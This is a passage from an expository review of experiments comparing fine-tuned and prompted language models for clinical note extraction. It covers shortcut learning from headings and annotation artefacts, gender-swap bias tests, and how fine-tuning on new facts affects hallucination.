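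Savage and colleagues "postulate" that supervised fine-tuning strengthens simple word association, while the rejected answers in DPO help a model to recognise more complex patterns, but their experiment doesn't test this. The DPO models also had more training in total, which could explain some of the gain. For a yes/no question such as urgency, the rejected answer is just the other label, so it adds no information that supervised training lacked. In the summarising task, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so a model that had learned to write more like GPT-4 may have scored higher for that reason alone.

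To test the conjecture, researchers could write pairs of cases that share nearly all their words but need different answers, such as "burning on urination for two days" and "no burning on urination for two days". If supervised training mostly teaches word association, supervised models should often give both cases the same answer, and DPO models should do so less often. For a fair comparison, the supervised models would need as much additional training as the DPO models.

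### What a prompt is worth in labelled notes

With no training examples, an encoder such as BERT is close to useless, but a decoder can follow written instructions. Researchers can therefore work out how many labelled notes an encoder needs to overtake a prompted decoder. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* traces the idea of measuring a prompt's value in labelled examples to Scao and Rush (2021).

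*Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (2025), by Ojemann, Xie and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, compares a fine-tuned clinical version of BERT with a prompted 13-billion-weight Llama 2 from 2023. The models had to decide whether a patient with epilepsy had been free of seizures since the last visit or over the past year. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 0 to 700 notes, in steps of 70, and tested both models on 300 notes. With 140 or fewer training notes, BERT did worse than Llama 2, and it was not significantly better until it had 420. With all 700, BERT reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for Llama 2.

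Llama 2's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 62 percent when the model had to answer in one word and 50 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It reached 74 percent only when the researchers supplied the date of the note in a separate, simulated exchange. Adding labelled examples to that prompt didn't reliably help. Accuracy was 68 percent with three examples, 76 percent with five and 61 percent with eight.

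Epilepsy specialists had written all the training and test notes behind the curve. On notes by other neurologists, the prompted model scored 76 percent and the fully trained BERT 67. On notes by doctors outside neurology, both did poorly, at 49 and 52 percent. A hospital relying on a learning curve from specialists' notes alone would have overestimated the benefit of its labelling.

The prompted Llama 2 was the weaker model, but it was good enough for some purposes. The team had previously used BERT on 84,675 notes to study how seizure outcomes differed between groups of patients. When they repeated the analysis with Llama 2, they reproduced 10 of the 11 significant findings.

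Le, Duong and Thieu (2023), in *Low-resource classification of mobility functioning information in clinical sentences*, found a similar result with an older model, Flan-T5, which has 11 billion weights. The model had to recognise sentences about a patient's mobility, and half of the 1,000 sentences were positive. With instructions alone, its F1 score was 0.832. LoRA training on 50 examples gave 0.871, on 100 gave 0.893 and on 250 gave 0.922. Adding one example to the prompt gave 0.865, but this required the whole labelled training set, which the researchers searched for the example most similar to each test sentence. With a randomly chosen example, the score stayed at 0.832.

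### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

Some of fine-tuning's largest leads are over small prompted models. Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, annotated 150 narratives from a Stuttgart emergency department. A German medical BERT, fine-tuned on most of them, found symptoms with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for GLiNER, which extracts any kind of term without further training, and 0.45 for Mistral-Nemo, a model from July 2024 with 12 billion weights.

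The team held back 15 percent of the narratives (about 22) for testing, but the results for the two untrained models are labelled as covering all 150, so the models may not have been tested on the same data. The fine-tuned model could also have learned the annotators' conventions, such as marking "Rückenschmerzen" (back pain) as a single unit. Before the two annotators agreed on these rules, the F1 between them was only 0.72. These conventions can't fully explain the gap between the models, however, because Mistral-Nemo missed about two thirds of the symptoms even when partial matches counted. The hospital's privacy rules limited the team to models that could run on the hospital's own servers, and they expect that a larger version of Mistral would have done better.

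Larger prompted models from 2023 and 2024 come much closer to fine-tuned models. GPT-4, released in 2023, averaged 86.1 percent on the four sets of reports that Liu and colleagues used, compared with 90.0 for their fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and 55.8 for the same Llama before fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Japanese researchers trained the 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 on 500 primary-care notes and reached an F1 of 0.906. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 0.875 with a few examples in its prompt, and the difference was not statistically significant.

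The choice of prompt can account for much of the apparent gain from fine-tuning. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, Baroian (2025) used GPT-4o to find drugs, symptoms and side effects in patients' posts on an internet forum. With a long, detailed prompt, fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the F1 score from 0.787 to 0.871. But a shorter prompt without fine-tuning scored 0.831, which removes about half of the gain. Baroian did not fine-tune with the shorter prompt, which could change the gain again.

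Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested prompting alone on a much wider range of material, including pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. They ran 15 models that hospitals can install on their own computers, with six styles of prompt. Models with 4 to 40 billion weights, such as Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1, averaged 0.77, close to the 0.78 of the largest models, while those under 4 billion scored 0.57. Models specialised for medicine averaged 0.73. The most successful prompts broke a task into a series of smaller questions and scored about 13 percent higher than plain instructions.

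The best combinations scored 0.81 on melanoma reports and 0.76 on sarcoma reports, close to the agreement between human annotators (0.76 and 0.78 respectively). The comparison favours the models because the team scored them against the consensus that the annotators reached after discussion, but scored the annotators against each other before that discussion. The team also picked the best of 90 combinations for each task using the same reports that supplied the scores. It did no fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning on a few hundred reports would have worked better.

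Two comparisons from 2026 include newer leading models. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction* (Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan, 2026) compares prompted models with BERT models trained on 518 notes in an earlier study. The prompted models had to find follow-up actions, such as a blood test to repeat, in 100 discharge notes. The best BERT model had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.668 over seven kinds of action, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.570 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.548.

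On the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence contains any action, BERT did better than GPT-5.2 on the measure reported for both, with an F1 of 0.866 against 0.813 for sentences with an action. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 did better, but it compares GPT-5.2's 0.895 with 0.668, which is BERT's average over the seven categories.

Some of BERT's advantage comes from how the dataset was labelled. Its creators automatically marked every sentence under headings such as "Discharge instructions" as an instruction to the patient. A sentence under such a heading that tells the patient to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic, often has only that label, so a model that also labels it a medication change loses points. GPT-5.2 scored 0.405 on medication changes, against 0.668 for BERT. A model trained on 518 labelled notes can learn the heading rule, but a prompted model needs the rule in its prompt.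 Dalmia and colleagues also gave the prompted models the notes 15 sentences at a time, which sometimes separated a heading from the text below it.

Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, show even more clearly how local rules affect such comparisons. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on radiology reports from the university hospital in Essen to predict each report's billing codes. The training set had about 450,000 reports, so the study doesn't test fine-tuning on small datasets. On 500 reports with their real billing codes, the fine-tuned model had an F1 of 70.3 percent, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, had about 58 percent.

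The team then removed 150 reports dominated by the hospital's own surcharge rules, along with 163 codes that had no basis in the text. GPT-5 now scored 89.5 percent and the fine-tuned model 74.2 percent, reversing their earlier order. These scores probably exaggerate GPT-5's lead, because the fine-tuned model had learned to predict surcharge codes that no longer counted as correct. Its recall was still 86.8 percent, but its precision was only 64.8 percent. GPT-5 scored below 12 percent on both sets of reports when its prompt left out the code definitions and two worked examples.

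### When a few hundred examples are worth labelling

These studies suggest that a few hundred examples mostly teach a model the output format and the local definition of a right answer. Small models gain the most. Llama 3.1's score, for example, rose from 55.8 to 90.0 percent. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* also reports poor to moderate results for prompted models on 109 concepts in Colombian notes. Fine-tuning often gained only three or four points over strong prompted models, but it gained more where the labels followed rules missing from the prompt. The current gap is probably smaller for tasks that depend on reading and medical knowledge, since stronger models have replaced even GPT-5.2. Better models won't close the gap for unwritten local rules, because a model can't work out an Essen surcharge from general knowledge.

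If clinicians can state a rule, they can usually put it in the prompt. The Vanderbilt rule that a dose change due to a side effect counts as positive takes one sentence. Labelled examples are more useful for habits that annotators share but have never written down, though a hospital should first check that it wants the model to copy them. In the discharge-note dataset, following the heading rule raises the score but leaves out the sentence about Lasix, which a doctor who needs a list of medication changes would want.

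Hospitals can run prompted models of 24 to 27 billion weights on their own computers, so privacy alone isn't a strong reason to fine-tune. The case for fine-tuning is stronger where the available hardware can run only a very small model, or where a hospital has so many notes to process that a large model would be too slow or expensive.

The Manitoba study of side effects is the closest of these comparisons to the 500-note example, though not an exact match. Its best trained approach outperformed its best untrained one, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the untrained approaches used a fairly small model.

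The hospital in the example could begin by writing down its definition of a side effect, prompting a strong model and reading the mistakes it makes on the 50 validation notes. Some mistakes will be due to a missing instruction and others to a wrong label. If most of the rest come from local habits that are hard to describe, labelling more notes for training makes sense. If the prompted model does well enough, the 350 training notes can be used for testing instead. The test set would then have 450 notes, 135 of them with a side effect, and the margin of error on a recall of 80 percent would shrink from 14 points to about 7.

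## Experiments that alter or withhold parts of the text

Reading a model's mistakes helps a team see why it goes wrong, but correct answers need checking too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a test that records only the final label can't show whether the model relied on the right evidence. Researchers can check this by removing that evidence and seeing whether the score drops, or by changing a detail that should not matter and seeing whether the answers change.

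### How a model comes to rely on a heading

Suppose the heading "Medication review" opens 40 of the 105 positive training notes in the 500-note example and 5 of the 245 negative ones. Of the 45 notes with the heading, 89 percent record a side effect, compared with 21 percent of the other 305. A program that answered yes only to notes with the heading would be right on 80 percent of the training notes, compared with 70 percent for one that always answered no.

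Using the heading also lowers the loss. A model that ignores the text gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving every note a 30 percent probability of a side effect. Giving 89 percent to notes with the heading and 21 percent to the others lowers the loss to 0.50.

The first few updates show why a heading can beat an individual medical fact. In the simplest kind of yes/no classifier, each note that contains a feature pushes that feature's weight by

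label − predicted probability

where the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the model starts at 0.3 for every note, the 40 positive notes push the heading's weight up by 0.7 each and the 5 negative notes push it down by 0.3 each, a total of 26.5. If amlodipine and swollen ankles appear together in three notes, all positive, the total push on that combination is 2.1. Once the heading's weight has grown, the model gives the 40 notes a probability of about 0.89 and each of them pushes by only 0.11. Any other evidence in those notes, swollen ankles included, then gets a much weaker push than it would have had without the heading.

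A language model is more complicated, because pretraining has already shaped its weights. It may have a single internal feature for "a drug harmed this patient", which covers a rash from penicillin as well as swollen ankles from amlodipine. If that feature were present in 80 of the positive notes and 20 of the negative ones, its total push would be 50, nearly twice the heading's. The model would probably still learn both, but it would rely more on the clinical feature. A model's reliance on a heading therefore depends on how well pretraining has prepared the clinical alternative, as well as on how common the heading is.

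About 11 of the 30 positive notes in the internal test would also have the heading, compared with only one or two of the 70 negative notes. If the model found those 11 only because of the heading, its recall would fall from 80 percent to 43 percent on similar notes without it.

Fine-tuning can teach a model a formatting habit that instructions no longer change. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, the prompt asked for section headings such as "Subjective", but the notes in the training data used the single letters S, O, A and P. The fine-tuned model used the single letters in all 250 of its notes. A leading general-purpose model, prompted without fine-tuning, followed the instruction in all 248 of its notes. The habit was harmless there because the scoring software could read both styles.

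### Withholding the evidence

If a model can predict the label without the part of the text that contains the evidence, something else in the data is correlated with the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this on a large collection of sentence pairs in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Crowd workers had read a photo caption and written three sentences about it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A simple classifier given only the written sentences picked the right label 67 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. To write false sentences, workers had often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping", or "cat" when the caption described a dog.

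MedNLI is the clinical version of that dataset. For *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) took 4,683 sentences from the past medical history sections of MIMIC-III notes and had four clinicians write three sentences about each, producing 14,049 pairs. For example, "Patient has type II diabetes" implies "Patient suffers from a chronic condition". The same simple classifier, which never received the clinical sentence, reached an F1 of 61.9, compared with 33.3 for guessing. Their best baseline model, which received both sentences, labelled 73.5 percent of the test pairs correctly. Micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy when every pair has exactly one label, so the two figures are comparable and the clinical sentence added less than 12 points.

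Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, identified words and phrases that predict the labels. False sentences tended to mention good health, with phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" and "no history of cancer". Possibly true ones named common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking. Definitely true ones used vague terms like "high risk" and "possible". Most of these phrases appear in about 0.3 percent of the sentences with their label, so no single phrase explains much. The clinicians' general strategies for writing the sentences were better clues to the label. Of the pairs in which the written sentence denied the problem or reported a normal finding, 83.8 percent were contradictions. This pattern is partly sound medicine, because intensive-care patients rarely have normal results, but a classifier can use it without any information about the patient.

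They then split the data into an easy and a difficult part by repeatedly training 64 simple classifiers on random portions of the data and moving the pairs that the classifiers usually got right into the easy part. On the difficult test pairs, the F1 of the classifier without the clinical sentence fell from 0.63 to 0.40, just above the 0.37 from always choosing the most common label. Part of this fall is expected, because the difficult pairs were selected for being hard for simple classifiers, and this classifier is also simple. A version that received both sentences fell from 0.51 to 0.40, and its lower starting score suggests that it could make little use of the clinical sentence.

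The classifiers in these MedNLI experiments averaged word representations and are much weaker than any current language model, so we can't infer from their scores how much a modern model would rely on the clinicians' habits. Those habits are still in the dataset, and a model fine-tuned on it can learn them.

Deleting the easy examples has problems too. Gururangan and colleagues note that if someone removes every false sentence containing "no", the word will then appear mostly under the other two labels and become a new clue. Many easy examples are also valid, such as those that rely on a dog being an animal. The researchers suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

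The habits found in MedNLI are less likely in a hospital's own records, because clinicians seldom write notes to order. Depression interviews have a problem closer to that of the pharmacists' heading. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder for long documents, on 107 interviews in which an animated interviewer called Ellie, controlled by a person in another room, asks volunteers about their lives. On 35 other interviews, it identified depression with an F1 of 0.72 using only the volunteers' words and 0.84 using only Ellie's questions.

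Ellie's questions depend on the earlier answers. She asks "How long ago were you diagnosed?" only after someone has mentioned a diagnosis, so a model can infer the earlier answer from the question. When the researchers kept only the second half of each interview, where most of the personal questions come, the score stayed at 0.84, and with only the first half it fell to 0.60. The heading "Medication review" may work in the same way. If pharmacists open that form because they already suspect a side effect, the model is detecting their suspicion and would be of little use on notes where nobody has suspected anything.

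*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three interview datasets, with more mixed results than its title suggests. On an Italian dataset of 116 people, Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the patients'. On the same 35 Ellie interviews as before, a similar model scored only 0.73 with Ellie's questions and 0.71 with the volunteers' words. But on 47 held-out interviews, it scored 0.53 with Ellie's questions and 0.68 with the volunteers' words. The researchers had chosen the best version of each model on the 35 interviews, which inflates those scores, and the scores on the 47 interviews have wide margins of error.

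### Drug use, alcohol and smoking

Pretrained models already have some surface patterns before fine-tuning. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, studied one in the social history sections of MIMIC-III notes. A model classified each patient's drug use as current, past, or absent or unknown. The researchers measured the false positive rate, the share of patients with no recorded drug use whom the model reported as current or past users. Such an error in a medical record can affect how staff treat the patient.

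They tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning with LoRA (rank 64, five epochs). The false positive rate fell from 73.1 to 32.4 percent in notes that recorded alcohol use, and from 37.4 to 12.2 percent in the other notes. The gap therefore shrank from 36 percentage points to 20, but the ratio grew from 2.0 to 2.7 because fine-tuning removed a larger proportion of the errors in the other notes.

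Smoking had a similar effect, and many patients both drank and smoked. The published percentages fit whole numbers of notes, so it is possible to work back to four separate groups:

| The note records | Notes without drug use | False positives before fine-tuning (%) | False positives after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and smoking | 86 | 81 | 41 |
| Smoking only | 76 | 66 | 32 |
| Alcohol only | 59 | 61 | 20 |
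| Neither | 146 | 23 | 2 |

After fine-tuning, the model made only three errors in the 146 notes that recorded neither drinking nor smoking. Nearly all its other false reports concerned patients who drank or smoked. It performed much better than the original model, but its errors were more concentrated in these patients.

To test whether the mentions caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them. Removing the words about alcohol reduced the fine-tuned model's false positives in the 145 alcohol notes from 47 (32.4 percent) to 39 (26.9 percent), which closes only about a quarter of the gap between these notes and the others. One reason may be that 86 of the alcohol notes also recorded smoking, which this edit left in place. The researchers report deleting alcohol and smoking mentions separately but not together, so removing both could have a larger effect. Notes about patients who drink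 may also be harder in other ways, for example if they discuss drugs at greater length.

The study's tables give only false positives, so part of the improvement could come from the model answering "none" more often and missing more real drug use. The paper also doesn't give the number of training notes. They come from SHAC, which has 4,405 sections in all, so the result may not carry over to a training set of 350.

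Prompting worked about as well as fine-tuning. With plain instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a false-positive rate of 66.2 percent on alcohol notes. Including three worked examples reduced the rate to 48.3 percent, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered it to 33.8 percent. On notes without alcohol, step-by-step reasoning gave a rate of 6.8 percent, lower than the smaller fine-tuned model's 12.2 percent.

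The fine-tuned model also made false reports more often about men than about women. In the alcohol notes, it did so for 38 of 104 men (36.5 percent) and 9 of 41 women (22.0 percent), a gap of 15 points with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 30. The gap in the smoking notes was similar, at 18 points with an interval from about 4 to 33, though many of the same patients are in both sets of notes. The comparison doesn't show that the word "male" caused the errors, because the men's notes may differ from the women's in other respects. Qwen, a prompted model with 72 billion weights, had a higher error rate for women in the alcohol notes.

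The original Llama linked drinking to drug use before fine-tuning on these notes, which greatly weakened the link but did not remove it. This is evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a surface pattern the model already had, as well as create a new one. A team that tests only the fine-tuned model can't tell whether fine-tuning created a pattern or weakened an existing one.

### Changing one word about the patient

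In a paired swap, the researcher runs the same note through the model twice, changing one detail the second time, rather than comparing notes from different people. Any difference in the answers must then come from that detail or from randomness in the model's output.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, changed the patient's stated gender in prompts given to Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights). Each prompt contained a hospital discharge summary, then the sentence "The patient is a" followed by the gender, and ended with a question about whether the patient had one of 16 conditions. Changing the gender changed about a quarter of the answers overall, ranging from 9.7 percent for gout to 53.5 percent for hypertension.

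The researchers changed the gender only in the prompt, not in the summary. In one of the two runs, the prompt would have contradicted any "he" or "she" in the summary, which may have caused some of the changes. A comparison with an equally small but meaningless edit, such as a reworded instruction, would show how many changes are specific to gender and how many could result from any small edit. Rewording the whole prompt reduced the overall rate from 25.1 to 21.2 percent.

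The summaries usually contain diagnoses, drugs and test results that are enough to determine whether a patient has a disease, so a model should rarely need gender as a clue, even though some of these diseases are more common in one sex. Gout, which is far more common in men, had the lowest rate of changed answers.

None of the models in this study were fine-tuned, so the figures describe only what a hospital would start with. Training on a few hundred notes might reduce the effect, as it did for alcohol and drug use, or increase it if the men and women in those notes had different labels. The researchers propose a correction that needs no training. It measures the model's leaning at each layer and adjusts only some answers. It lowered the rate for hypertension to 38.0 percent and the overall rate to 21.5 percent, so most of the inconsistency remained.

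### Inspecting influential words and features

Researchers withhold or swap text to test for patterns they already suspect. They can also look at what a trained model weights most heavily, which may reveal a pattern that nobody suspected. This is easiest for models that count words. Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, trained a random forest on 630 surgical notes about 311 children at one American hospital. It identified the type of operation with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.88 in a cross-validation that kept each child's notes in the same fold.

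Cox and colleagues listed the most influential words for each operation, and most were ones a surgeon would expect. But the list also included "wish proceed" and "take operative". The software had stripped out small words and endings, so these are probably the remains of stock phrases such as "the family wished to proceed" and "taken to the operating room". Neither phrase indicates the kind of surgery. Cox and colleagues suggest that the model may partly be using the phrasing of particular surgeons or of the hospital. They add that several surgeons wrote the notes and that the templates changed during the study, which should reduce this risk. Holding out one surgeon's notes at a time would test this directly.

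A fine-tuned language model has no such list, because its features are spread over many internal values. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts those values into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at each word. A language model then read the passages that activated each feature most strongly and labelled the feature as clinical or as an artefact, such as formatting or marks left by de-identification. They counted a feature as an artefact only if three separate runs agreed, but no clinician checked the labels. They blocked the artefact features while fine-tuning two encoders to predict death within 30 days of discharge, using 49,832 notes.

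Blocking artefacts in a late layer of one encoder, ClinicalBERT, raised its F1 from 0.26 to 0.30. Blocking the same number of features related to death made the results worse, which suggests that the labels were broadly right. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training is simpler but had mixed effects. In the comparison for an earlier layer, deletion lowered ClinicalBERT's F1 from 0.25 to 0.22 but raised that of a second encoder, Clinical-Longformer, from 0.20 to 0.30.

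Because the test notes came from the same Boston hospital as the training notes, a true shortcut, like the pharmacists' heading, would raise the test score, and blocking it should lower the score. The score rose instead, so many of the blocked features were probably noise that the model had fitted by chance, like the words "and" and "hospital" in the diabetes classifier at King's College London. The experiment is good evidence that artefacts get into clinical models, but it does not show how much blocking them would help at another hospital.

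### Checks for a small project

A team with 500 notes can run versions of all these tests, and most of them need no new labels. The easiest is to train a simple classifier on material that should not be enough to predict the label, such as the headings, the length of the note and the author's job title. Its scores need to be compared with those from giving the same answer for every note. In the 500-note example, the rule based on the heading alone has an F1 of about 0.53, but always answering yes already gives 0.46. The rule's advantage is clearer in accuracy, at 80 percent against 70 for always answering no. A high score shows that the data contain a clue, but doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses it. A low score is only mildly reassuring, because a clue may work only in combination with the words the team withheld.

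The team can edit the test notes to find out whether the fine-tuned model uses the heading. Deleting the heading affects only about 13 of the 100 notes. Inserting it into the negative notes is more informative, because nearly all 70 of them lack it and the right answer is still no. The model answered 62 of the negative notes correctly. If inserting the heading changed 20 of those answers to yes, the heading alone would have reversed about a third of them.

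If an edit changes "rash after penicillin" to "no rash after penicillin" in a note that records no other side effect, the answer to whether the note records a side effect should change from yes to no. A model that still says yes is probably matching words. Clinicians have to decide the right answer for each edited note, because intuition about whether an edit changes it is unreliable. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on medical questions, clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5 percent of the edits that altered clinical evidence. A note may mention a side effect three times, so an unchanged answer after one deletion doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted sentence. Edited notes can also read oddly, and the model may be reacting to that.

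Swaps are useful for testing details that should never affect the answer, such as the patient's gender, the ward or the style of writing. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, shows how to keep the comparison fair. Clinicians first discarded the cases in which a rewrite might have changed the right advice, which removed roughly 10 to 23 percent of the gender swaps. The researchers then recalculated the original score on the remaining cases, so that the scores before and after the rewrite covered the same cases. On one dataset, a version of Qwen still lost 11.5 points when the wording became more colourful. Swaps measure only consistency, so a program that answered "none" to every note would pass them all.

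Reviewing influential words is the only one of these checks that doesn't require guessing the problem in advance, but the reader has to notice what is wrong. "Wish proceed" is easy to spot in a list of surgical terms, but "amlodipine" would look plausible in a list of words that predict side effects. If all the amlodipine notes in the training set happened to be positive, a model might flag every patient who takes the drug, and a clinician reading the list would probably approve. The team could catch this by replacing "ankle swelling" with "blood pressure well controlled" in those notes, but only if someone thought to try it.

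The most serious gap in all of these checks is that they miss patterns nobody thinks to test. The dermatology model that relied on ink around skin lesions would have passed any number of tests that swapped the patient's age or sex. Developers are especially likely to miss habits that are normal in their own hospital, because a phrase that every colleague uses doesn't look like a pattern to them. They may notice it only when the model is run on notes by people who write differently.

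## Experiments on whether fine-tuning adds medical knowledge

Even a model that has learned none of its hospital's habits can misread a note because it lacks a medical fact. Suppose one of the 500 notes reads "Ramipril started in March. Dry cough since April. Chest clear, X-ray normal." Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, and ACE inhibitors often cause a dry cough. Only a reader who knows this can see that the note is a clear yes, as with the earlier note about amlodipine and swollen ankles.

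A model may also fail on this note for reasons unrelated to pharmacology. If it lacks the output format, it may write a paragraph about the causes of cough when the software requires yes or no. If it lacks the local definition, it may answer no because the doctor never called the cough a side effect, even though this hospital, like the Manitoba team, counts side effects that the doctor missed. Clearer instructions can often fix both problems, but the fact about ramipril has to come from pretraining, the prompt or the training notes.

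Without the fact, nothing in this note explains the label, so the model can lower its loss only by memorising the note or by associating the word "cough" with yes. If it learns that association, it might flag coughs in patients who have a cold.

### Teaching a model facts it could not recall

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the controlled experiment that most later work builds on. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and general-knowledge questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which answers the model could already give, they asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and collected 170 answers per question. If none was right, they classed the question as unknown (36 percent of questions). If the model's most likely answer was right in all ten prompts, they classed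 it as highly known (24 percent). The other 40 percent fell in between.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, and tested each fine-tuned model on separate questions whose answers were not in the training sets. The model had to rely on its pretraining, so a falling test score meant that it was wrongly answering questions it could have got right.

The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Its score on held-out questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. A simple equation fitted the results well:

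test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half unknown, the equation predicts 40.6 percent accuracy once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4 percent once it has learned both. The loss was larger than this average for the facts the model was surest of. After 50 epochs on unknown examples alone, it answered 56 percent of the highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98 percent after 50 epochs on highly known examples.

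Stopping training early, after five to ten epochs, avoided most of the harm. Scores were then almost the same whether or not the researchers had removed the unknown examples, because the model had barely learned them. Three epochs on 350 clinical notes would probably cause little of this harm, but for the same reason they would add few new facts. The experiment also applies more closely to models that answer questions or write text than to a classifier trained only on yes-or-no labels.

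### Interference between related facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause of the damage by training a small model from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts its training data contained. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

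Language models of this type alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model has memorised. The attention patterns in Zucchet and colleagues' model changed very little during the collapse. The researchers also reproduced the main effects in a tiny network with no attention, which is good evidence that the damage happens in the feed-forward layers.

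In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 design with open models, mainly a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown questions and tested it on other highly known questions. Accuracy on these peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on known questions only, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

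They then varied how much the new facts resembled the old ones by teaching the model which country each of a set of invented places belongs to. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points after the model learned a million places with realistic names, but by at most 4 points after a million coded places. With 10,000 places and two intermediate kinds of name added, the drops for the four kinds were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The drop was larger for names whose internal representations in the model, before this training, were more similar to those of real cities.

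These results count against two other explanations. If the model were running out of room, a million codes should do as much harm as a million names. If training simply taught it to give confident answers regardless of what it knew, the kind of name should not matter either. Kaplan and colleagues propose that each new fact changes the scores for old facts in proportion to the overlap between them:

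change in an old place's score for a country = learning rate × push towards that country × overlap between the two places

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, while learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly affects Milan.

None of these experiments used drug names, which overlap a great deal. Amlodipine, felodipine and nifedipine, for example, share an ending and belong to the same class, so teaching a model about one might change its answers about the others. The change need not be harmful, because related drugs often share side effects, whereas the countries in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had no such pattern.

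### Freezing layers and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the loss. One was to train only some of the layers. Another was self-distillation, in which they first trained the model for one epoch on known questions and saved a copy. They then trained on all the questions with an extra term in the loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × (difference between the model's probabilities and the copy's)

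λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in these experiments. The penalty lets the model learn new answers but discourages other changes in its predictions.

| Training | New facts learned (%) | Accuracy on held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | over 93 | 91 |
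| All weights, known questions only | none taught | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers suits teams that want to teach a format or a definition without changing the model's factual knowledge, while self-distillation suits teams that want to add facts. With LoRA, accuracy on the known facts was between 78 and 84 percent at every rank tested, so a small adapter alone does not protect the model's existing knowledge.

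Fine-tuning on more ordinary data, 15,000 examples of general instructions, did less damage. The same Qwen model's accuracy on held-out facts fell by only 2.6 points overall. It rose by 3.1 points with self-distillation and by 4.3 points with attention-only training.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested a different remedy, which was to choose training text that agrees with the model's existing knowledge. One of its datasets has 500 medical terms for training and 100 others for testing. Before fine-tuning, Wikipedia supported 34.6 percent of the claims that Mistral 7B made about the test terms. This rose to 56.8 percent after training on Wikipedia text. It rose to 68.8 percent when the model was instead trained on its own claims, after removing those that a simple classifier, using the model's internal activations, had classified as false.

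The test terms were not in the training data, so neither version could have learned facts about them. Fine-tuning must have changed how the model used its existing knowledge. Part of the gain came from making fewer claims, since training on Wikipedia text cut Mistral's answers from 66 claims to nine.

### Codes the model half knew

Medical codes are a clean test of whether fine-tuning adds facts, because nobody can work out an arbitrary number by reasoning. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of abnormal findings used in genetics, gives ataxia (poor coordination) the code HP:0001251. *Prior Knowledge Shapes Fine-Tuning Success for Biomedical Term Normalization* (2025) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 (eight billion weights) on all 18,988 terms in active use, with five phrasings of each question and three epochs of training. The study then tested the model on the codes of 799 terms that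 occur in neurology notes.

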